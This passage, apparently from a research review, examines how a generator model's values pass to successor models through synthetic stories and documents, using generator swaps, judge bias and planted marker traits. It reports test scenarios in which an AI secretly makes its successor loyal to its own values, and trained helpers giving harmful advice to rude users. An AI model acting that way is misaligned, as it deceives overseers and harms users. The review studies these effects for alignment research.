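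The range is narrow, and good answers to the same maths problem will look alike whatever the models' history. To check the measure, Lee and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on the evaluation data. Its score rose with each pass, from 3.55 to 4.22 on one set of prompts. This confirms that the measure responds to copying, but not that a high score on new questions means copying took place.

Later work also casts doubt on the judges. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, asked two judge models to identify the teacher of each of 12 public models descended from students of DeepSeek-R1. The judges were right about 11 or 12 of the models on maths prompts, but only none or one on conversation prompts. Identifying a teacher is a different task from rating likeness, but both depend on noticing resemblance, and a persona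 shows more in conversation than in maths.

The other measure, Identity Consistency Evaluation, looks for models that claim to be someone else. A program repeatedly rewrites prompts to get round a model's training about its own name and maker, and GPT-4o mini checks the answers against a list of facts. There are three ways of counting:

- The loose score counts any contradiction about the model's identity.
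- The strict score counts only answers in which the model claims to be another known system.
- The hard score also requires that the prompt contain no identity-related keywords, so that the question can't have suggested the answer.

GLM-4-Plus, Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3 gave the most suspicious answers, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Doubao gave almost none. Qwen-Max often mentioned Claude. Human checks supported the strict score but found that up to 22% of the contradictions under the loose score were false alarms. For DeepSeek-V3, the rate fell from 34% under the loose score to 25% under the strict one and 7% under the hard one, so in many cases the model may have taken the name from the prompt.

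A bigger objection comes from Lee and colleagues' own comparison of models before and after assistant training. Qwen 2.5 72B's strict score was 21% as a base model and zero after assistant training. They interpret this as a sign that base models are more heavily distilled. It is at least as likely that a base model has no settled identity and continues whatever the prompt resembles, including ChatGPT conversations posted online, and that assistant training then teaches it a name. If so, the score depends mostly on how thoroughly the developer taught the name, and a successor could inherit a generator's values without claiming to be it.

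### Whose values did Synthetic Persona Pretraining pass on?

Minder and colleagues' experiment is closer to what a developer does when commissioning training text. They wrote a constitution and had Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, write first-person reflections judging 51.4 million documents by the constitution's principles. These documents were about a tenth of the pretraining collection, and an automatic classifier rated half of them harmful and half benign. The reflections averaged 53 tokens each and made up only about 0.55% of the training text.

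The largest models had 3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and trained on 500 billion tokens. Some trained on the reflections throughout pretraining, some only at the end, some at both stages and some never. All then responded to Chiu and colleagues' dilemmas. Truthfulness and justice ranked highest for the models that had trained on reflections from the start, while learning and creativity ranked highest for the others.

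Minder and colleagues compared these rankings with other models' using rank-biased overlap, a measure that gives more weight to agreement near the top of a list. Identical rankings score 1. Random rankings of the same 16 values average 0.51, because the lists share more values the further down they are compared. The model that saw reflections at both stages averaged 0.69 against six flagship models and scored above chance with each. The models without early reflections scored below chance, as did every version of a smaller model with 1.7 billion parameters.

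The appendix figures cannot show whether the generator stands out from other models, so they don't establish that it passed on its values. They cover six flagships, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, DeepSeek and Meta, but not Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which wrote the reflections. On a separate test of choices that fit the constitution, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 91% to 93%, depending on the scoring method. A Gemma model that had no part in the training scored 93% on the same questions, so the generator does not stand out on that test.

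The constitution may explain much of the resemblance. When the researchers asked Claude Fable 5 which values the constitution favours, it put privacy in the top group and learning, creativity and adaptability in the bottom group. Chiu and colleagues had found that flagship models all ranked privacy first or second and the other three values near the bottom. A successor that learned exactly the values the developer specified would therefore resemble the flagships, whichever model had written the reflections.

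Every version, including the comparison models without reflections, went through post-training on 300,000 conversations with answers that the Qwen generator wrote under the constitution. The experiment therefore measures what the reflections added to that shared influence. It also suggests that the chat answers alone were not enough to produce the flagship-like ranking, since the models without reflections still ranked learning and creativity highest.

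Minder and colleagues compared four possible generators, but only on the quality of their writing. Each generator annotated the same 5,000 documents, and a judge model accepted 95% of Qwen's reflections and between 89% and 93% of the others'. All the training runs with reflections used Qwen's, so there is no successor trained on another generator's reflections to compare.

### Finding the generator among many candidates

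A high correlation between two models' value profiles can't show that one helped train the other, because most assistants have a lot in common. Chiu and colleagues noticed that Gemma 3 12B ranks values much as Gemma 2 27B does, and suggested that the older model might have helped train the newer one. That is possible, but Google made both models and may have used similar data and instructions for each.

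It helps to ask whether the successor is closer to a candidate than one would expect of an unrelated model. Jang and colleagues built a method on this idea for patterns of grammar, and the same correction can be applied to value profiles. For each candidate, one takes its similarity to the successor, subtracts its average similarity to the other candidates, and divides by how much those similarities vary:

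standardised similarity = (similarity to successor − average similarity to other candidates) / standard deviation

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a successor's profile correlates at 0.85 with candidate A and 0.80 with candidate B. A correlates with the other candidates at 0.82 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.04, so its standardised similarity to the successor is 0.75. B averages 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.08, so its standardised similarity is 2.5. B is the better guess for the parent because it is much closer to the successor than to the other candidates, while A is about equally close to all of them. Partial correlation has a similar aim, since it statistically removes what the models share.

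Jang and colleagues name a candidate only if it beats the runner-up by a set margin, and otherwise give no answer. The margin matters when the real generator is missing from the list, because some model will always rank first. It also matters when the list includes closely related models, such as successive releases of the same model, which may be too similar to tell apart. Getting no answer doesn't rule out the candidates, since later training may have removed the evidence.

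Longer profiles also make strong correlations less likely to arise by chance. Two random rankings of 16 values have about a 1 in 20 chance of a correlation above 0.5 or below -0.5, so a search through 20 unrelated candidates would produce one such correlation on average. With 150 traits, the threshold for the same 1 in 20 chance drops to about 0.16. The real improvement is smaller, because traits such as "calm" and "patient" tend to rise and fall together.

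The missing step would take little effort for Minder and colleagues' models. Researchers could give the same dilemmas to Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and the three generators they rejected, then check whether Qwen's profile is unusually close to the successors'. A match would not show how much came from Qwen's reflections and how much from its chat answers.

### Answer formats and biased judges

Small successors often can't be tested in the same format as a large generator. Minder and colleagues found that their models picked the first option about 95% of the time, regardless of its content, so asking each question in a single order would mostly measure position bias. They therefore presented each four-option question in four orders, with each option appearing once in every position, and summed the log-probabilities the model gave each option. The option with the highest total counted as the model's choice.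 For the dilemmas, they also shuffled the two actions.

Later training can also make a model worse at answering in the required form. After extra training on chemistry, one model's total probability for the four answer letters fell from 0.60 to 0.14 because it had begun to reply in sentences. Rewording the question so that the letter completed a sentence restored most of the lost accuracy. Without the rewording, the researchers might have mistaken a change in answer format for a loss of values.

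Another model usually grades free-text answers, and these judges tend to favour models related to them. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) trained separate student models on the answers that GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B gave to the same 30,000 prompts. The three generators then judged contests between the students. If GPT-4o gives its own student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gives the same student 40%, GPT-4o's figure is 20% above their average of 50%. The paper's bias score averages this excess over the two judges, each scored on its own student.

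For GPT-4o and Gemini, the score on one set of hard questions was 29% with Mistral students and 37% with Qwen students. A score of 37% means that a student wins roughly twice as often when its own generator is the judge as when the other generator is. GPT-4o and Llama showed almost no bias towards their own students when paired with each other. The bias was strongest for the smallest students and grew with the share of machine-written text in their training. It was also strongest on subjective questions, which include most questions about persona. A different judge may not remove the bias, because it can extend to models of the same family and to models trained on each other's output.

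Li and colleagues measured which answers judges preferred, and a judge that scores traits might not make the same mistake. If it did, it would inflate the apparent inheritance. In the earlier invented example, generators A and B scored 80 and 50 for deference and their successors scored 62 and 56, which gave a coefficient of 0.20. Suppose the judge is a relative of A and adds 3 points to anything that sounds like A. A's score becomes 83 and its successor's becomes 65, so the coefficient rises to 9/33, or 0.27, although neither model has changed.

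Maiya and colleagues' study has this weakness, since GLM 4.5 Air both taught the students and judged which traits they showed. They acknowledge that this may introduce bias and circularity, and recommend human raters and a second judge. A developer measuring a generator's influence could choose judges unrelated to any of the generators. Where judged tests and multiple-choice dilemmas disagree, the developer could rely on the dilemmas, which need no judge to read the answers.

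## Swapping or removing one generator's stories

To find out what a generator contributed, a developer has to train the successor again with something else in place of that generator's stories, then compare the two successors' scores. The comparison shows only the effect of the differences in their training, so what it measures depends on what replaces the stories.

### What to put in the stories' place

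In this table, generator A wrote the original stories and generator B is another model.

| Replacement for A's stories | What drops out | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| No stories | The base model and the post-training | The lesson, A's habits and the effect of extra text |
| Neutral stories by A | The extra text, and habits that A shows in any story | The lesson, as A tells it |
| B's stories from the same outlines | The lesson, the outlines and habits that A and B share | The differences between A's writing and B's |
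| Human stories from the same outlines | The lesson and the outlines | A's habits, including those common to most models, set against the human writers' own |
| A's stories, reworded by B | The lesson, and A's plots and characters | The difference between A's wording and B's |
| A mixture of A's and B's stories | The lesson, and part of A's influence | How A's influence depends on its share |

Leaving the stories out is the simplest control, but it reveals least about the generator. In the earlier invented example, the successor scored 45 for deference without stories and 62 with A's. The 17-point gain combines the effects of the lesson, A's way of telling it and training on more text of any kind. Extra text can have a large effect in small models. An untrained Llama model scored 10.2% on Brazilek and Tidmarsh's test of compassion towards animals. Training it on 5,000 general question-and-answer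 pairs raised the score to 17.2% with one dataset and 20.4% with another, probably because the model got better at answering questions.

Neutral stories control for the effect of training on extra text. Suppose A also writes stories of the same length in which nobody has to defer to anyone, and the successor trained on them scores 49. Then 4 of the 17 points came from training on A's fiction at all, and 13 came from the lesson as A told it. Brazilek and Tidmarsh used a control of this kind, training one model on documents about animal welfare and another on documents about urban density from the same pipeline. After further training on unrelated questions, the first scored 55.7% and the second 44.8%. That 11-point gap measures the effect of the topic and is little evidence of the writer's influence, because the writer's general habits are in both sets. Neutral stories can also shift a trait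 by themselves, even when carefully balanced, so the developer still needs the successor trained on no stories.

A generator swap measures the imprint directly. Suppose B writes from the same outlines and its successor scores 56, compared with 62 for A's successor. The imprint is then 6 points. Rewording the stories can show how much of that comes from plot and how much from prose. Suppose a successor scores 60 after reading A's stories in B's words, and 58 after reading B's stories in A's words. Changing the plots then moves the score by 4 points and changing the prose moves it by 2, whichever is changed first. Real results would rarely add up this exactly. Rewording also tends to smooth a text, so A and B should each reword their own stories too. Otherwise, the comparison can't separate the effect of changing the writer from the effect of rewording.

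*Story Imprinting* used one model to write the dialogue and another to write the narration. It kept the dialogue and the narrator model fixed and changed only the narrator's instructions. The same method would suit a test that swaps narrator models. Giving several of them the same dialogue and neutral instructions would show what each adds unprompted.

Human stories are the only replacement that can reveal habits shared by all the available generators. But they are expensive at the scale of Anthropic's 12,000 stories, and stories by a hundred human authors would vary far more than a hundred stories by one model. That variety, rather than anything specific to machines, might then explain a difference between the successors. Having one model reword both sets would make their prose more similar, but it would also add that model's habits to the human stories.

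Mixtures show whether splitting the work among generators dilutes their influence. The total number of stories should stay fixed, with B writing whatever share A doesn't. If influence is proportional to share, a half-and-half mixture gives a score of 59, but it may not be proportional. In *Story Imprinting*, GPT-4.1 was trained on 6,000 stories, of which none, 100 or 2,000 showed a helper giving harmful advice after an insult. With none, the model gave harmful advice to rude users in 0.9% of conversations. With 100, or 1.7% of the stories, the rate was 16%, and it was higher still with 2,000. The researchers included that behaviour deliberately and it was easy to learn, so a generator's subtler habits may need a larger share. Still, a developer who gives a generator they distrust a tenth of the stories can't assume that it will have only a tenth of the influence.

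### Three generators and one template

Brazilek and Tidmarsh ran the published experiment closest to swapping story generators. They gave the same template to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Grok-4-Fast and Claude Haiku 4.5, and trained Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 documents from each. The documents included policy memos, research abstracts and news articles, but no fiction. For each document, a program filled in the template by choosing at random from lists of 50 institutions, 40 subject areas, 8 document types and 7 styles of reasoning. The template included instructions to mention "recent Berkeley research" showing that helpful, harmless and honest AI systems naturally develop empathy for non-human beings, and to include realistic statistics.

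The successors then took the Animal Norms In Moral Assessment (ANIMA), a test of 26 questions. One is a request for good ways to move a colony of foxes out of a city park. A judge model marks each answer pass or fail on whichever of 13 criteria are relevant, such as whether it considers the harm to the foxes and offers gentler options. The t-value in the table is the difference from Gemini's successor divided by the standard error of that difference.

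| Generator | Successor's ANIMA score | Difference from Gemini's | t | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 46.7% | none | none | none |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.4% | 8.3 points | 3.32 | 0.0009 |
| Grok-4-Fast | 37.3% | 9.4 points | 3.76 | 0.0002 |

The untrained model scored 10.2%. Training on even the weakest set of documents added 27 points, while changing the generator added at most another 9. As in the invented example, most of the gain did not depend on the generator. Without neutral documents for comparison, though, we can't tell how much of that gain came from learning compassion and how much from practice at producing sensible text.

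The p-values overstate how certain the gaps are. They imply a standard error of 2.5 points, which includes variation in the test but not in training, because there was only one training run per generator. If scores varied with a standard deviation of 3 points when models were retrained on the same documents, the standard error of each gap would be about 4.9 points. The gaps would then be 1.9 and 1.7 standard errors, both below the usual threshold of 1.96. Brazilek and Tidmarsh also didn't correct for testing many hypotheses, but this matters less here because both p-values would still be small if doubled.

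Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the generators' own training explains the result. In their view, developers optimised Grok for reasoning and mathematics and Haiku for speed, which may have left less room for ethical nuance, while Gemini's broad training in following instructions preserved more compassionate values. This would be a true imprint of values, which is possible, but the experiment doesn't test it. They don't report the generators' ANIMA scores, so we can't compare the gap between successors with the gap between generators. Even if the generators ranked in the same order as their successors, three models would do so by chance one time in six.

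Several more mundane explanations fit equally well. Gemini was the default writer throughout the project, so the template had probably been tuned to suit it. The method relies on repeating phrases such as "welfare considerations" in many settings, so a generator that varies its wording more would weaken the lesson even if its persona showed just as much concern for animals. The three sets had equal numbers of documents but may have had different numbers of tokens. Temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, may also have differed. Gemini's was 1.0, and Grok's is unknown.

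The template calls for invented research, and a generator that tends to avoid making up findings might hedge them or describe them as hypothetical. Its successor would then learn the lesson less well, and a lower compassion score would result from the generator's honesty. Reading a sample of documents from each generator could quickly check for this.

The judge is a problem too, since it was also Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. In their work on preference leakage, Li and colleagues found that judges can favour models trained on their own output, and only one of the three successors here was trained on the judge's output. Regrading the saved answers with an unrelated judge and scoring the generators would both cost little, and a few more training runs of an 8-billion-parameter model on 1,000 documents would be affordable. Until someone does this, the experiment provides good evidence that the writer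 can matter, but the evidence about why is weak.

The 9-point gap between generators might also shrink in a finished assistant. In another comparison in the same paper, a model trained on compassionate documents scored 36 points higher than one trained on compassionate question-and-answer pairs. The difference fell to 6 points after both had trained on 2,500 unrelated examples, and to half a point after 5,000. Brazilek and Tidmarsh did not report whether the gap between generators also shrinks with such training.

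### Three teachers and the same questions

*Learning to Learn from Context* changed the teacher while keeping the questions identical. GLM-5.2 wrote all the questions, and then GLM-5.2, Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-2.4T each answered them. Each copy of a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, trained on one teacher's answers. The paper is about a skill, answering questions about long documents, but it compares each student with its teacher on two traits. One of them, the length of reasoning before an answer, is stylistic. The lengths below are medians in tokens.

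| Teacher | Teacher's score | Student's score | Teacher's reasoning | Student's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 20.9% | 19.8% | 2,821 | 2,936 |
| Kimi-K3 | 27.0% | 19.7% | 3,764 | 4,109 |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 23.9% | 22.8% | 7,850 | 7,626 |
| None | none | 13.7% | none | 3,026 |

Fitting a line through the three pairs gives a transfer coefficient of about 0.91 for the length of reasoning and −0.02 for the score. Kimi was the strongest teacher and produced the weakest student, but its student scored only 0.1 points below GLM's, and the standard error of such a difference on a test of 1,899 tasks is about 1.3 points. Surprisingly, Kimi's 6-point advantage over GLM did not carry over to its student.

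The researchers think the student copied Kimi's brevity without the ability that makes brief reasoning sufficient. In one task, the model had to play Mervin, a grumpy neighbour who helps install a doorbell and gruffly deflects personal questions. The user had lost a screw and asked whether Mervin had one at his house. Kimi and Qwen both handled this correctly. Kimi's student reasoned for 155 tokens and dealt only with the screw. Qwen's student reasoned for 408 tokens, identified the question as possibly personal, and followed the rule.

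A later experiment in the paper gives this some support. With a penalty on long reasoning during reinforcement learning, the median was 4,012 tokens and the score was 20.9%, compared with 10,481 tokens and 24.6% without the penalty. But longer reasoning didn't always score higher. With another version of the reward, the median was 14,398 tokens and the score was only 22.8%.

Other differences between the teachers could have produced the same pattern. Qwen and its student come from the same family, and related models may pass on traits more easily. Even good answers can also be hard for a particular student to learn from. *Find Your Optimal Teacher* (2025) describes a way to pick a teacher for each prompt by weighing the quality of an answer against how learnable it is for that student. Similarly, a small successor might miss the deference that a subtle story generator conveys through irony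 and implication, but learn it from a blunter generator with weaker values.

Reinforcement learning then nearly eliminated the 3-point gap between the students on the main test, where GLM's student rose to 24.5% and Qwen's to 24.6%. The reinforcement learning had used tasks like those in that test. On CL-bench Life, a companion test of tasks from everyday life, the gap grew from 2.2 points to 4.7, and GLM's student got worse. This suggests that tests resembling post-training may not detect a generator's imprint, so it is better to look for it in situations that post-training did not cover.

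The choice of teacher also had side effects. On IFBench, which tests whether a model follows unusual instructions, the student scored 57.7% before training, 71.7% after learning from Qwen and 55.7% after learning from GLM. A developer who tested only the skill being taught would have missed this 16-point difference, which users would notice.

### Adding documents without changing the writer

*Alignment Pretraining* is a good example of the comparison with no stories, the first row of the table of replacements. It trained language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. One model trained on ordinary text, and another on the same kind of text plus the documents about well-behaved AI, which made up about 1% of the total. The test had 4,174 short scenarios, each offering a good action and a tempting bad one. In one scenario, the model has to design its successor,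 and the bad option is to make the successor secretly loyal to the model's own values.

In the scenarios on which the documents were based, the model trained on ordinary text chose the bad action 45% of the time, and the model trained with the added documents chose it 9% of the time. In 1,503 other scenarios that the document writers had not been given, the rate fell from 40% to 6%, so the second model had done more than memorize answers. *Alignment Pretraining* averaged each result over eight versions of the prompt, with the options in both orders, to limit the influence of wording.

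Both models then went through the same post-training. Afterward, the rates were 34% and 9% with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, and 35% and 13% without it. The gap shrank from 36 points to 25 with the instruction and 22 without it, so post-training weakened the effect of the documents but did not erase it.

Adding documents about badly behaved AI throughout pretraining raised the rate of bad choices to 51%. After post-training, however, that model's rate fell to 21%, below that of the control model, which was trained on no synthetic documents. When similar documents were added only at the end of pretraining, the rate after post-training was 42% or 43%, higher than the control's. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad conduct may make it easier for post-training to remove. Whatever the reason, an effect measured before post-training may reverse in the finished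 assistant.

*Alignment Pretraining* does not isolate the influence of any one writer model, because it reports no results by writer. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite wrote all the documents for an earlier forum version, and the full paper added two versions of Olmo, Nvidia's Nemotron Nano and Apriel. The paper's 36-point improvement therefore combines the effects of the lesson in the documents, whatever the six models have in common and the average of their separate habits.

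Comparing the good documents with the bad ones is more informative. The same group of models wrote both sets about the same scenarios, with opposite endings, so if each model contributed equally to both sets, the writers' general habits cancel out. The gap between 9% and 51% is then an effect of what the documents teach. A generator swap would keep the endings the same and change the writer. The researchers have released their documents, and if the files record which model wrote each one, someone could train six successor models, each on a single writer's documents, without generating new ones.

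The researchers also tested fiction. One set consisted of 5,219 public-domain stories rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a steadfast artificial companion. Another had 28,872 stories about a virtuous being with an invented name. Both improved the model's choices much less than the article-like documents did. Fiction may teach less per token because much of it is scenery and plot. But the stories also had lower stakes than the test and resembled it less. Because format, subject and source all changed together, the result can't be attributed to any one of them. The researchers call for a comparison with stories from the same source as the documents.

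### Making the comparison fair

Two generators given the same outline will rarely write equally long stories, and which differences to correct depends on the question. A developer choosing a generator wants to know what will happen if A writes the stories, including its longer scenes, so the developer needs an uncorrected swap. This also matches the definition of the generator imprint. A researcher who suspects that A's values are responsible wants length held constant, so that an effect of longer text isn't mistaken for an effect of those values. Trimming A's stories answers the researcher's question but would remove part of the imprint if A conveys its values through long, reflective scenes. It is best to report both results.

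Topic is easier to match. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) describes documents about different favourite animals that share a common frame and differ only in the animal's name and a background paragraph. The researchers also fixed the share of each genre. Story outlines could specify setting, cast, dilemma and ending in the same way. But tighter outlines reduce the generator's imprint, so a developer should test the instructions it intends to use.

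Quality filters can undo the matching. Suppose 95% of A's stories pass a check and only 70% of B's do, with most of B's failures on the hardest dilemmas. B's successor then trains on fewer stories about hard dilemmas, and the developer may attribute the filter's effect to B's values. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) used the same prompts, filtering rule and number of accepted examples for a teacher with a planted preference and for a neutral one, but the accepted examples may still come from different prompts. When measuring their teachers, Zhao and Zhong avoided this problem by giving all of them the same prompts in the same order, regardless of which answers had passed. The developer could keep only the outlines for which every generator wrote an acceptable story.

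Commercial generators differ in so many ways that matching them cannot isolate one trait. Researchers can build a better pair by training two copies of one model to differ in a single respect, as *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* did with its animals. Swapping a deferential copy's stories for a defiant copy's would come much closer to isolating the effect of the generator's deference. However, a trait added by brief training may be cruder and easier to pass on than one that developed with the rest of a persona.

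### Cost and small-scale tests

*Alignment Pretraining* did not repeat any of its full runs with a different random seed because each took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a specialised AI chip. It also tested a method that uses less compute, in which a model that had finished ordinary pretraining trained on 1 billion more tokens, half from synthetic documents and half repeated from earlier material. If training time is proportional to tokens, that stage takes roughly 36 H100 hours. Adding the 4 billion tokens of example conversations from post-training brings the total to about 180 hours, excluding the final round of preference training. At that rate, the 31 runs per generator that the earlier example needed for a precise coefficient would take about 11,000 hours for two generators, little more than half the time of one full run.

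Before post-training, adding the documents late cut bad choices to 1%, compared with 9% when they were spread through pretraining. After post-training, without a special instruction, the rates were 15% and 13%. Testing generators only on base models would therefore measure effects that mostly don't last, so even a small trial should include post-training.

The order of the training stages may also matter. Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that ordinary chat training greatly reduced the benefit of their documents, while *Alignment Pretraining* found that much of the benefit survived. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suspect the results differ because they sometimes added documents to models that already had assistant training. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* reviews several other studies and finds the same disagreement. In one, the effects tended to disappear after reasoning training, and in another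 they depended on the training configuration. A small trial should therefore copy the order of the developer's real pipeline, and a null result from it doesn't rule out an imprint in a larger model.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have given the same story instructions to several generators and then tested the models trained on those stories for a broad range of persona traits. Brazilek and Tidmarsh compared three generators, but tested only one value and did not use fiction. *Alignment Pretraining* gave its models a personality questionnaire of 8,000 items, but pooled the text from its generators. Jang and colleagues trained students from the same base models on the outputs of three teachers. Each student reproduced its own teacher's patterns of grammar, so changing the teacher changed the style, but the study did not test values. Zhao and Zhong covered 30 preferences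 at a time, but their teachers wrote numbers and code, and every student started from the same model as its teacher.

The questionnaire results from *Alignment Pretraining* suggest that such a study would need sensitive tests. The added documents greatly changed the models' choices in dilemmas about AI safety, but the models hardly differed on five general traits, including openness and agreeableness. They differed somewhat on darker traits such as psychopathy, but post-training removed most of that difference. If adding a billion tokens of documents changes general personality so little, changing which model wrote them may have an even smaller effect.

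The compute required is no longer a good reason to skip the experiment. Five generators with four training runs each would take about 3,600 chip-hours using the low-compute method, less than a fifth of what one full run takes.

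## Planting marker traits in the stories

A generator swap takes at least one training run per generator. Researchers could instead plant a different odd habit in each generator's stories, train one successor on all of them, and see which habits it picks up. A habit planted for this purpose is called a marker trait, or tracer. *Story Imprinting* used markers to find out which characters an assistant learns from, and much of its method would also work for comparing generators.

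### Bees and crows

The researchers had a model write each story in two steps. The model first wrote a dialogue in which one person asks another for help. At some point the person asking rules something out, and from then on the helper keeps bringing up bees or, in other stories, crows. The model then added narration around the dialogue. In one story, Oona is working out the shelf life of lemon-tahini bowls and tells her colleague Selcuk not to use a contaminated dataset. He agrees, then remarks that crows store food partly according to how shiny the wrapper is. He later tells her that crows remember human faces and drop walnuts in the road for cars to crack.

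The researchers turned each story into a training example in which a user asks for a story and the assistant replies with it. The user's request never mentioned the habit. After this finetuning, they tested the model in ordinary chat, with a second model playing the user. The user might ask about feeding a puppy or planning a family dinner and, after two exchanges, forbid something, such as lasagna. A judge model scored the replies from 1 to 10 for how much they talked about bees, and separately for crows. The researchers counted scores above 5. A single passing mention earned 3 or 4, so the model had to mention the animal repeatedly to count.

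The habit is nonsensical so that it has only one likely explanation. If a model becomes more polite after reading about polite people, the stories may be responsible, or politeness may be a side effect of finetuning. A model that answers "no lasagna, please" with facts about the waggle dance almost certainly got the idea from the stories. More natural behaviours sometimes occur even in models that haven't been trained on stories about them, so a small effect of the stories would be hard to detect. In the experiment on helpers who give harmful advice after an insult, Kimi-K2.6 gave harmful advice to 2.6% of rude users before training, and to 5.0% after training on stories without the behaviour. It often seemed to be backing down from good advice because the user was angry.

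A model might still learn bees more easily than crows, so the researchers built every training set twice, swapping the animals between the two kinds of character, and averaged the results.

### Which characters the assistant copies

The main experiment used 8,000 stories. In half of them the helper was friendly and gave good advice, and in the other half the helper was dismissive and wanted the conversation to end. Half the stories of each kind contained the prohibition and the animal, and the rest contained neither. Kimi-K2.6 wrote the stories and was trained on them, with two runs for each assignment of the animals.

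The resulting assistant showed the helpful characters' marker in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' in about 10%. The helpful characters also had more influence than sarcastic helpers, saboteurs who gave dangerous advice, and peers who asked as many questions as they answered. The gap was smallest, about 30% to 20%, when the other characters were polite people seeking help. *Story Imprinting* concludes that assistants learn more from characters who resemble them, and calls this the affinity effect.

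A simple association between words can't explain the difference, because both kinds of story mentioned an animal after a prohibition. The model had also learned both habits. When a system prompt (standing instructions given before the conversation) told it to be dismissive, the dismissive characters' marker became more common than the other. A marker's absence from ordinary chat is therefore weak evidence that the model ignored the stories.

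Helpful and dismissive characters differ in many ways, so another experiment used placeholders to change only the name of the helper's university, such as Yale or Wichita State. GPT-4.1 adopted the marker of helpers from elite universities in 49.6% of conversations and the marker of helpers from other universities in 21.7%. Each story mentioned the university about five times, far more than a normal story would. Still, the result suggests that background details that a generator adds without the developer specifying them could affect how much its stories influence the successor.

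### Human characters and the persona selection model

All these characters were human, which may be a problem for the persona selection model, in which training selects one of the characters a network can imitate. Each training example paired a request for a story with the story. Almost any obliging writer would write a story when asked, so the example should provide little evidence about whether the Assistant itself brings up bees.

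*Story Imprinting* offers another explanation. The network's internal state just after a prohibition in a story may resemble its state at the same point in a chat, which would lead it to continue both in the same way. The two states should be closer when the model's current persona is more like the story's character. To test this, the researchers wrote a helper character who was sarcastic, used numbered lists and ended every reply in French. They used system prompts to give the trained model these features one at a time. As the model became more like that character, it generally used the character's marker more and the ordinary helper's marker less. In preliminary tests, stories about AI characters did not transfer significantly better than stories about humans.

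The conflict may be smaller than it looks. Marks and colleagues argue that networks represent the Assistant using features learned from human characters, and that this representation is close to those of helpful professionals. If the stories changed how the network represents helpful people in general, they could have changed the Assistant too. A test on DeepSeek-V3.1 Base, which had no assistant training, fits this reading. After finetuning on the stories, the model favoured the helpful characters' marker when it imitated a helpful assistant from examples. But on this reading, training adds new habits to a whole type of character rather than only selecting among characters the network already knew.

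Whichever explanation is right, a generator could influence a model's persona through stories that contain no AI, including the neutral stories a developer might use as a control.

### Preferences shown only in the narration

A generator's own preferences would probably be less obvious than a sudden interest in bees. The experiment that produced Reese's distaste for spreadsheets planted a subtler trait. In its stories, the helper gives competent advice, either about spreadsheets or to someone going through a hard time, while the narration uses body language to imply that the helper likes one kind of task and dislikes the other. Two judge models removed any story whose narrator named the preference outright, for instance by mentioning distaste.

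The researchers trained Kimi-K2.6 on 4,000 stories of each kind, with four runs per set, and asked it to choose between pairs of tasks. Some pairs included tasks that were not in the stories, such as solving a hard sudoku or finding a romance novel for someone's mood.

| Training stories | Chose spreadsheets over emotional support | Chose logic over comforting books and films |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 38% |
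| Neutral narration | 43% | 36% |
| Helper seems to like spreadsheets | 66% | 61% |
| Helper seems to dislike spreadsheets | 16% | 32% |

The implied preference moved the choice of spreadsheets by 50 points and the choice of logic by 29 between the last two rows. The model had evidently learned a broader preference for analytical work from descriptions of fingers, posture and breathing.

The test measured the model's stated task preferences, which may not predict how it handles a spreadsheet when a user asks for one. The researchers also told the generator to include the preference, so the experiment shows that narration can pass a generator's leanings to the model, but not that generators add those leanings unprompted.

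The choice of control also affects whether a change can be attributed to the planted trait. GPT-4.1 chose spreadsheets 24% of the time before training and 19% after training on the "dislike" stories. Training on neutral stories also moved it substantially away from spreadsheets, so the 5-point fall can't be attributed to the implied dislike.

### When a balanced control moves the answers

An experiment on charitable giving provides a stronger reason for caution. The researchers wrote 6,000 stories in which one character defends a moral position to another. Half the advocates prioritized future generations, and half prioritized people alive today. In one version, the future-focused advocates came from elite universities and the present-focused ones from less prestigious universities. A second version reversed this, and a third assigned universities at random as a control. The three versions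 were otherwise identical.

GPT-4.1 then recommended one of two fictional charities, such as one that watches for new pathogens and one that distributes malaria nets.

| Training stories | Chose the future-focused charity |
|---|---|
| None | 16.3% |
| Balanced control | 69.2% |
| Elite characters favour the future | 71.8% |
| Elite characters favour the present | 44.8% |

The balanced stories used as the control moved the answer 53 points towards the future on their own. Compared with the untrained model, elite characters who argued for the present seem to have pushed the assistant 28.5 points towards the future. Compared with the control, they pushed it 24.4 points towards the present, as expected. The other version's effect shrinks from 55.5 points to 2.6 when it is measured against the control instead of the untrained model.

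It isn't clear why this happened. Training on equal numbers of arguments for both sides might bring a lopsided model closer to 50%, but 69.2% is well past that. The shift also depended on the test. On open questions about the same moral issues, the control corpus only raised GPT-4.1's future-focused answers from 25.2% to 27.5%, while Kimi-K2.6 moved a long way on both tests. Each trait therefore needs its own comparison with a control successor on the same test, because a developer can't measure the effect of neutral stories once and subtract it from every other result.

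### Giving each generator its own marker

This design would apply the method to generators, but no study has reported results from it. Three generators, A, B and C, would write stories from the same outlines. In half the stories, someone would forbid something, and the generator would leave blanks for the helper's odd remarks. A program would then fill the blanks with facts about an animal from a fixed list, much as the researchers filled in the universities. This would prevent any generator from gaining an advantage by writing livelier animal facts. It would also let the developer change the markers without generating new stories.

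The developer would mix the three sets in equal amounts, train successors on three versions of the mixture, and rotate the animals:

| Version | A's marker | B's marker | C's marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bees | Crows | Otters |
| 2 | Crows | Otters | Bees |
| 3 | Otters | Bees | Crows |

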